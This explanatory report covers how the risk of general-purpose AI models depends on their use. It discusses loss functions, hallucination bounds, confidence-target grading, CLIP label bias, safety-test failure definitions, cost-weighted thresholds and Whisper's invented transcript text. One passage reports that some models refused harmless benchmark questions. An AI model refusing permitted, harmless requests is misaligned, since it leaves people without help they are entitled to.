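# Assessing risk when an AI model is used for tasks it was not trained on

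## Background: training tasks, uses and the vocabulary of risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks, from summarising documents to answering medical questions or writing computer code. Its training has a much narrower aim, usually to predict the next word in a text. This makes the model's risk hard to assess, because each test covers a particular task and particular inputs, and people may later use the model for another task, with other inputs, where errors could do more harm. Safety engineers faced a similar problem long before AI, whenever a component that worked in one machine went into another, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

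A model that summarises documents occasionally puts a false sentence into a summary. Someone uses it to shorten a review of a comedy about two flatmates who want to get out of their lease. The summary contains the sentence "The tenants can leave with one month's notice", although the review gave the period as three months. This does no harm to a reader who is choosing a film for the evening. But if the same false sentence appears in a summary of a real lease, and the tenant relies on it and moves out, the landlord can claim two more months' rent. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) compares these two uses, a film review for private reading and a legal contract, and points out that a low rate of false summaries may be a low risk with the review and a high one with the contract.

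### How developers make a general-purpose model

Many researchers call such a model a *foundation model*, a term Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They rejected "general-purpose model" because that name did not convey that the model is unfinished until somebody adapts it to a task.

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*. The developers feed the model a very large amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 3% to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The training program then computes a penalty by comparing these probabilities with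 the token that actually came next.

The rule that sets the penalty is the *loss function*. In general, a loss function assigns a penalty to each output, and so fixes what counts as an error and how bad it is. The usual one in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is −ln(0.08), about 2.5, if that token was "participants", and −ln(0.03), about 3.5, if it was "students". The program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because they are already in the text.

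A model's *training task* is what the developers optimise it to do. In pretraining, that is only next-word prediction. The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so it doesn't depend on how much the word matters. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to "not" in "the tenant may not sublet", and 0.3 to "charming" in a film review. The penalty is 1.2 in both cases, although getting "not" wrong would reverse the meaning of the clause.

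Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it instructions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare the model's answers, and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that a program can check and finds correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages and says that pretraining alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, which was pretrained and then trained further to become an assistant that follows a written statement of values. Crowd workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

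The later stages bring the training task closer to what users want, but it is still a stand-in. Bommasani and colleagues call the pretraining task a surrogate, "often just as a means to an end". Ratings are also a stand-in, because a crowd worker who prefers one lease summary to another will not be signing the lease and may not have read the original carefully.

Developers combine a model with other software into a *system* before people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins models such as GPT-5 to a chat interface, web access and other components. Often a different company builds the system, such as a customer-service chatbot, and the people who trained and tested the model may never learn what the chatbot is for.

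### Models built for one problem

Older machine-learning models were mostly built for one task. Piorkowski and colleagues give the examples of deciding whether to approve a loan, setting the temperature of an air conditioner and telling whether an image shows a cancerous cell. Developers collected data for that task, trained the model on it and tested the model on more data of the same kind. The loan model's error rate in testing was therefore also an estimate of how often the bank would misjudge applicants, at least while the applicants stayed much the same. "Model and use were effectively one and the same", as Piorkowski and colleagues put it, so nobody needed to assess the two separately.

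Even a model with a single purpose can have a gap between its training task and its use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for the severity of the illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. They had only one such gap to look for, whereas a general-purpose model can have a different one for every use people find for it.

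A risk assessment of such a model must describe the use as well as the model. A *use case* is a specific purpose for which identifiable people use a system in an identifiable setting. For example, tenants might use a housing charity's app to summarise a lease before they sign it. The *context* is the circumstances around that purpose, such as who reads the summary and whether an adviser checks it. Piorkowski and colleagues build a method for identifying risks on this separation, but they call a whole domain, such as hiring and promotion, a "use case" and the specific problem a "use". Bommasani and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about the impact of a model that could end up in any number of unforeseen systems.

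### Errors, hazards and harm

Engineers have fairly settled terms for what can go wrong, though people in AI do not always use them the same way. The housing charity's app can illustrate these terms, with invented figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An output that is wrong by the standard of the task at hand | The summary gives one month's notice; the lease requires three |
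| Failure | The system stops performing a required function, or performs it outside its specified limits | The charity tolerates one wrong notice period in 200 summaries; the app produces one in 100 |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | Tenants rely on summaries that may be wrong |
| Harm | Damage to people, property, rights or the environment, whether or not an error caused it | A tenant moves out and owes two months' rent |
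| Severity | How bad the harm is | Two months' rent is a serious loss, but most tenants can recover from it |
| Risk | The probability of a hazard leading to harm, together with the severity of that harm | One chance in 2,000, per summary, of owing two months' rent |

The entries for hazard, harm and risk closely follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. The entry for failure comes from a software standard that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts. In that standard, "error" means a faulty state of the system or a human mistake, whereas in machine learning it normally means the wrong output itself.

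The definitions differ more over what counts as harm. ISO/IEC limit it to people's health, property and the environment, so the tenant's debt would probably not count. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the UK Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), includes economic loss and psychological injury. This wider definition suits language models better, because much of the damage they can do comes from influencing what people read and believe. For severity, the lexicon refers to European product rules, which set four grades based partly on whether the victim can recover.

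Some errors do no harm, as with the film review, but a model can also do harm without making an error. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that someone asks for fun places to visit nearby. It replies with an address and a real person's name, email address and phone number, all of which may be correct.

Heavy users of these systems make a similar distinction. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained use of language models, participants treated invented facts as a routine problem and put harm in a separate category, for outputs with consequences that another prompt could not undo. One participant described an exchange about sterilising laboratory specimens in which the model recommended ethanol for the frogs, which would have killed them. An engineer would call that advice an error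 and a hazard, and would speak of harm only if someone had followed it.

According to ISO/IEC, the probability in the definition of risk includes exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the lease app, the hazardous event is a wrong notice period, and a test on leases can estimate how often it happens. No test of the model can measure how many tenants rely on the app or how many of them would open the lease before moving out, because these are facts about the use. Suppose the app gets the notice period wrong once in 100 summaries, and one tenant in 20 acts on the summary without checking, whether it is right or wrong. The chance of harm is then 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000.

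Actual assessments are seldom that precise. Khlaaf gives the example of a hazard in which a language model's output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates its severity "critical" and its likelihood "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but leaves the method for determining such a likelihood to further research.

Safety engineers also distinguish between a system doing what its designers intended and a system doing no harm, because a system can work exactly as intended and still injure someone. In Khlaaf's example, one requirement for a self-driving car is that it take the correct lane for its turn. A separate safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make other road users brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that, conversely,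 an unreliable model can be part of a safe system if something, such as an adviser who reads every lease, stops the wrong outputs before they do damage.

### What a new use can change

When a general-purpose model is put to a new use, the inputs, the standard for judging errors and the consequences can all change. These changes tend to happen together, but they are worth separating because each calls for different evidence.

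Film reviews are short and mostly in everyday prose, while a lease may have forty pages of defined terms and cross-references. A model that summarises reviews well may summarise leases badly, even if both sets of summaries are judged equally strictly. General-purpose systems also do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an app that did well on English leases may make more errors on Welsh ones. Statisticians call this kind of difference *distribution shift*.

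The same output can be good for one use and bad for another, because the standard of error changes. A lease summary that leaves out the clause on pets is fine for somebody who wants the gist, but wrong for a tenant with a dog. Piorkowski and colleagues note that invented statements may matter a great deal in a summary of web search results and perhaps not at all in brainstorming for creative writing. An error rate from one of these uses cannot simply carry over to the other, because different things would count as errors.

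The same error can have different consequences for different users. A law student and a tenant might put the same lease into the same app and get the same wrong notice period, but only the tenant could owe extra rent because of it. Li and colleagues included contrasts like this in a US survey of 960 people, which used 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Two of the scenarios involve what the researchers classify as a failure of commonsense reasoning. In one, the chatbot tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K. In the other, it suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Across the survey, perceived risk depended more on the context of use than on the type of failure. These results measure perception, and people often misjudge risks, but the recipe does seem more dangerous than the trivia answer.

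This also applies outside AI. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, asks readers of Communications of the ACM to imagine someone firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun and the trigger pull are the same and equally reliable, but firing is much more dangerous in the mall. Leveson also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, and the software could not store the larger value.

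Boeing made a similar inference when it argued that its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new aircraft. The subsystem differed in key ways in the airliner, and pilots were not told about the differences. After a series of fatal accidents, authorities grounded the entire fleet for well over a year.

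## What counts as an error depends on the task

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before measuring a model's error rate. This looks easy for a lease summary, since the notice period is either right or wrong. It is harder for a model that can also write stories, sort photographs and refuse requests, because an output that is wrong for one task may be right for another.

### Valid outputs and errors

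Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a definition general enough for all of these jobs. They take all the plausible outputs a model could give to a prompt and divide them into two sets with no overlap: the valid outputs, V, and the errors, E. If q(x) is the probability that the model produces output x, its error rate is the total probability of everything in E:

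err = q(E)

Suppose a lease requires three months' notice. Asked how much notice the lease requires, a model answers "three months" 90% of the time, and "one month" or "two months" the rest of the time. Its error rate on that question is 10%.

The definition applies however outputs are divided between V (valid) and E (errors). Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, so they count any output with at least one such statement as an error, except in fiction. Suppose someone asks a model for a paragraph about a flood in a small town, and it invents a mayor called Helen Marsh who orders an evacuation. A novelist could use the paragraph, but an editor who wanted a summary of reports about a real flood could not. If 30 paragraphs in 100 contain an invented person, the error rate from this cause is zero for the novelist and 30% for the editor,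 even though the model and the paragraphs are the same.

The novelist could have avoided confusion by asking for a story, but a prompt does not always contain the information that separates V from E. Kalai and colleagues define validity by the prompt and response alone, and they acknowledge that this misses some errors. In their example, a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The tenant with a dog is in the same position if the app leaves out the clause on pets. Anyone assessing a use case therefore has to define a separate set of errors for it, based on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. This applies even when the inputs stay the same, although a new use often changes them too.

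### Why a well-trained model still gets facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, the kind that pretraining produces, can make false statements even if its training text contains only true ones. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier job of telling whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a quiz made up of single statements. Half of them come from the training text, which by assumption is all valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this quiz. It answers "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Call the share of wrong answers err_quiz. Then:

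err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more possible errors than valid outputs. The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between how often statements that pass the 1/|E| threshold appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's output.

The model answers a quiz question wrongly when it accepts an error or rejects a valid statement. Errors and valid training statements each make up half of the quiz, so 2 × err_quiz is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid training statements it rejects.

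- If the model accepts k of the |E| possible errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|. It must therefore produce them at least k/|E| of the time, which is the share it accepted.
- If the model rejects, say, 15% of the valid training statements, a calibrated model also produces rejected statements about 15% of the time, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for only a little of that 15%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

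Adding the two parts gives the bound. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and δ is 1%, it must produce a false birthday at least 18.5% of the time.

A model could avoid the bound by having a large δ, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If the slope were not zero, scaling them in one direction would lower the loss, and training would tend to move the model that way. The loss function therefore pushes the model towards calibration, and a calibrated model makes errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones.

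Birthdays are hard in this way because they follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so the date has to be in its training data. The researchers estimate how many birthdays are missing from that data using a method of Alan Turing's, which is based on the share of examples that appear exactly once. A fact that appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so many such facts suggest that many others are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

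The full theorem subtracts more from that 20%, including a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is nearly 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the term is about 1.5 points, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. Both error rates assume perfect calibration.

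A finished product can still avoid factual errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be a terrible model of ordinary text. Developers can bring a model somewhat closer to this behavior after pretraining, but only if they treat "I don't know" as an acceptable answer.

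### Whether "I don't know" is an error

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response. Most tests in effect treat it as an error, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know," so developers who train and select models for high scores on these tests encourage the models to guess.

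The researchers propose to state a *confidence target*, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and set out the marks: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence is above the target.

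For t = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

The choice of target can reverse a comparison between models. In an invented example, two models get the same 100 questions about leases. The bold model answers all of them and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The cautious model answers 70, gets 66 right and 4 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30.

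| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 30 |

The top row is ordinary benchmark grading, where the bold model scores comfortably higher. At a target of 0.5 the two models are almost level, and at 0.9 the bold model would score higher by answering no questions at all. The bold model is the better choice for a pub quiz team, which loses nothing by guessing wrong, but probably not for a tenant who is about to give notice.

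Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the harm it is likely to do. They consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they settle for targets that are explicit even if somewhat arbitrary. This compromise is sensible for comparing models in general, but someone assessing a single use case knows the application and the users, and can at least try to set a penalty that fits them.

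### When the deployer writes the labels

Some systems let the deployer decide directly which errors are possible. Older image classifiers came with a fixed list of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text, so a deployer can give it any list of labels and it will pick the one that best matches a picture.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of this freedom. They gave the model 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of 21 labels, 14 of which combined a race with a gender. They included the other seven to look for offensive outputs. Four were non-human, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three related to crime: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs. The rate was about 14% for photographs of Black people and below 8% for every other group.

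CLIP also gave a non-human or crime-related label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the same photographs through the same model, the figure for this age group fell to 14.7%. For people in their fifties, it barely changed, from 19.1% to 18.6%.

A deployer who left out the seven offensive labels would have brought all these figures to zero, but the association would still have been in the model for the next deployer whose list included "suspicious person". A test with an ordinary list of labels would also have missed the problem, because those errors would not have been possible.

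A model has more ways to be wrong when it chooses from a longer list of labels. When Agarwal and colleagues asked CLIP to identify celebrities, it was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from and 43.3% with 1,000. Errors also depend on the confidence threshold for attaching a label. When CLIP labelled photographs of members of the US Congress with a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

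CLIP is an old model and these results do not describe current ones, but the mechanism is still common. A company that asks a language model to sort customer emails into "complaint", "query" and "fraud" is also writing a list of labels, and the model has to assign one of them even to an email that fits none.

### Narrow and broad definitions of failure

Safety testers also have to decide what counts as a bad reply to a harmful request, and people can reasonably disagree about this. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how much this decision matters. The test used 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, including fraud and weapons, and collected 100 replies to each prompt from each model. Another language model then classified the replies.

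Under a narrow definition, a reply is an error only if it contains harmful content. The medium definition adds replies that do not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if they give no dangerous instructions. The broad definition also includes gibberish. The results for two small open models follow.

| A reply fails if it contains | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
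| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS in every row, but it could be two and a half or eleven times worse, depending on the row. If only gibberish counts as an error, the order reverses, because GPT-OSS produced it in 6.1% of its replies and Gemma in none. Gibberish would probably only annoy a chatbot user, but it could be the main worry if another program acts on the model's output.

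Under the medium definition, a reply that discusses a harmful request in a safe, academic way still fails unless it also refuses outright. A company running a homework helper for teenagers might want that rule, but a fraud investigator who asks how a scam works would consider a refusal the failure.

From these rates, Broadwater also estimates that 100,000 queries would produce about 19,500 failures with Gemma and 7,800 with GPT-OSS on the broad definition. Broadwater treats these estimates as conditional on the test setup, and they would apply only to a service whose users sent requests like the 90 test prompts. The sorting of replies is also less precise than the reported decimals, because it relied on one automated judge and a manual check of 100 replies.

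### One right answer or sixteen

A model can fail Broadwater's test by not refusing, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as a wrong answer because its questions are harmless. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Only Anthropic's models refused any. On the test's strictest measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, and it would have scored 67.4% if refusals and other failures to produce an answer had counted as correct.

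The strictest measure also requires a model to be consistent. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

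Small differences between models grow under the stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be right. The drop also depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually scored 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time and get the others right every time.

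A person who asks a model one question about a picture, and can look at the picture themselves, may care only whether that one answer is right. For a warehouse that uses a model to count stock from photographs all day, a run of correct answers is a better measure of success. It also matters whether the errors are predictable, because if the model always miscounts overlapping boxes, staff can learn to count those themselves.

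Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so neither score estimates how often these models fail in everyday use. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right without a calculator or other tools.

### Traces of the training task

In these examples, the deployer or tester decides which outputs count as errors, regardless of how the model was trained. Training may still affect which errors the model makes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model keeps traces of next-word prediction even when it is used for other tasks. They predicted that it would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

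Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Anyone who knows the rule can decode any message, whether or not it makes sense. GPT-4, then one of the best models, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a scrambled string of words.

GPT-4 also did better on more common ciphers. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could surely decode a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are far more common in internet text than any others, and they were the only shifts on which GPT-4 scored above 3%.

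The researchers use Bayes' rule to explain the effect of likely answers. When a model cannot decode a message with certainty, it tends to give the possible answer that is most probable as text. They tested this by putting an odd word in an otherwise normal sentence. The correct decoding of one message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own".

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that such tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the work with OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in solving problems step by step. Most of the gap between common and rare versions of a task disappeared. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas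 o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

The effect of answer likelihood was more persistent. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 also did worse on rare versions of a task again when the researchers made the task harder. For instance, when all the words began with "i", it was worse at sorting them in reverse alphabetical order than in normal alphabetical order.

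By autumn 2026, people were using general-purpose models on ciphers that experts had failed to break for centuries. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve in six hours a coded letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, and it both transcribed the marks and broke the code. Nobody had published a full reading, so the model could not have recalled one from its training text.

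This result shows that models trained on next-word prediction can handle some ciphers that are not common online. It does not test the narrower claim that they do better when the correct answer is likely text. Napoleon's staff wrote sensible military prose, and a codebreaker recognises the right solution partly because it reads like language, so a bias towards likely text could have helped. To find out whether the bias remains, researchers would have to give a current model ciphers with both likely and unlikely answers and compare the results, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1.

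Humanity's First Exam offers a little evidence that something similar persists. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all the answers the 18 models gave, on questions chosen to trip models up. People make this kind of mistake too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

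The part of the 2023 claim that has held up best is that a model may drift towards more usual wording when it is unsure. This effect was still large in o1, even though the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, and the Napoleon letter does not show whether newer models have lost it. Whether the drift is a fault depends on the use. McCoy and colleagues point out that changing "owl" to "own" is welcome when somebody wants a typo corrected. In a lease summary, the same tendency could turn an unusual term into a common one, and the result would look normal to the tenant. Anyone testing the housing charity's app could include some leases with unusual notice periods, such as five weeks, and check whether the summaries keep them.

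## How the same error rate can mean different harm

An ordinary error rate counts every error as equally bad, even one that harms nobody, like the false sentence in the film review. It also leaves out the harm that correct outputs can do, as when a chatbot gives out a real person's phone number. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier list of harms that includes a less obvious case, compromising somebody's privacy by correctly inferring private facts. If an employer asks a model whether a member of staff is pregnant, and the model works it out from her public posts, a test of accuracy would count that answer as a success.

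### One classifier, two sets of costs

An assessor can account for harm by weighting each kind of error by how much harm it does. In an invented example, a model screens 10,000 new accounts, of which 100 are fake. Its *sensitivity*, the share of fake accounts it flags, is 90%, so it catches 90 fakes and misses 10. Its *specificity*, the share of genuine accounts it does not flag, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine accounts. In total, it makes 505 errors, an error rate of about 5%.

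A bank and an email provider both use this model. At the bank, an employee checks every flagged account, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and we score its harm as 1. Thieves can use a missed fake account to move stolen money, so we score a miss as 50. The email provider's system closes flagged accounts automatically. A false alarm there locks a real person out of their messages, which we score as 100, while a missed fake account sends some spam, which we score as 5. Correct decisions score 0 in both cases.

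| | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 495 × 1 = 495 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 995 |
| Email provider | 495 × 100 = 49,500 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 49,550 |

The error rate is the same, but the errors cost about fifty times as much at the email provider. Both companies could also compare using the model with not screening, which would let all 100 fakes through. That would cost the bank 5,000, so the model saves it about 4,000. It would cost the email provider only 500, so the model raises its costs almost a hundredfold. Not screening would produce 100 errors instead of 505, so a bank that looked only at the error rate would switch off a useful model.

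### Choosing a threshold

The email provider may still be able to use the model if it flags fewer accounts. Many classifiers give each item a probability, and the system flags items whose probability is above a *decision threshold* chosen by the deployer. Let p be the probability that an account is fake, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss.

- Flagging the account is a mistake if it is genuine, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
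- Leaving it alone is a mistake if it is fake, so the expected cost is p × M.

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the system should flag the account when

p > F/(F + M)

The bank's threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the email provider's is 100/105, or about 95%. If an account has a 10% chance of being fake, the bank should check it and the email provider should leave it open. The confidence targets for language models follow the same logic, with "I don't know" as the alternative to answering.

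Suppose the model sorts the 10,000 accounts into three groups:

- 25 accounts with a 96% chance of being fake, of which 24 are fake
- 560 accounts with a chance of about 12%, of which 66 are fake
- 9,415 accounts with a chance of about 0.1%, of which 10 are fake

The bank's threshold flags the first two groups, which produces the 10 misses and 495 false alarms above. The email provider's threshold flags only the first group.

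| Accounts flagged | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Cost to bank | Cost to email provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2% | 10 | 495 | 5.05% | 995 | 49,550 |
| Above 95% | 76 | 1 | 0.77% | 3,801 | 480 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 1.00% | 5,000 | 500 |

Each company's best threshold is a bad choice for the other. With a threshold of 95%, the email provider does slightly better than with no screening. The bank would pay nearly four times as much as it needs to, even though its error rate would fall from 5.05% to 0.77%.

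The formula only works if the probabilities are accurate. If 90% of the accounts in the first group were fake, rather than 96%, closing one would cost the email provider 10 on average and leaving it open would cost 4.5, so the provider would do better to leave them all open.

### When nobody knows the costs

The developer of a general-purpose model could object that it cannot know how much harm each kind of error would cause, because it does not know who will use the model or what for. Even the bank cannot be sure that a miss is exactly 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

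An error rate counts misses and false alarms equally, which assumes that their costs, M and F, are the same. The threshold is then 50%. In the example, this threshold flags the same 25 accounts as one of 95%, so a bank that minimised its error rate would pay 3,801 instead of 995.

A developer can avoid assuming that misses and false alarms are equally harmful by reporting them separately, at several thresholds. Whoever deploys the model still has to choose one threshold, and that choice implies a view about how harmful each kind of error is, even if nobody has discussed it.

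The choice of threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and a rough ratio is often enough. Compared with the 95% threshold, the 2% threshold produces 494 more false alarms and 66 fewer misses, so it is better if a miss is more than about 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm (494/66). The bank's managers could disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 50 and still prefer the 2% threshold.

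*Cost curves* extend this comparison to every ratio. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, the horizontal axis shows the relative cost of the two kinds of error, and the vertical axis shows the expected loss. Each threshold is a straight line, and the lowest line at a given ratio shows the best threshold for it. An assessor who knows only a range for the costs can check whether one line stays lowest across that range.

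Deciding whose losses to count is harder. When the email provider closes a genuine account, it may lose a subscription, while the customer loses years of messages. If the provider counted only its own loss and set F to 5, its threshold would fall from 95% to 50%, and it would close accounts that had almost an even chance of being genuine. An assessment should therefore state whose losses its figures include.

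### Invented sentences in speech transcripts

The screening example gives every false alarm the same cost, but errors of one kind can vary a great deal in how much harm they do. Speech recognition is a good example. Its standard measure is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, point out that the measure counts every substitution equally, whether the system writes a slur or a harmless word that sounds the same as the right one.

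Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied a more serious kind of error, in which OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers gave it 13,140 short clips from recorded interviews, nearly 40 hours in total. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

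The made-up text in Whisper's transcripts usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the clips in both April and May 2023. They looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. Checking these by hand, they found made-up text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss any clip for which Whisper produced the same made-up text both times.

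The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. What the researchers call false authority, such as a link to a website or a YouTuber's sign-off, appeared in 8%. Many of the rest were confusing but fairly harmless, such as a sentence about Cinderella's dress that Whisper repeated in slightly different words.

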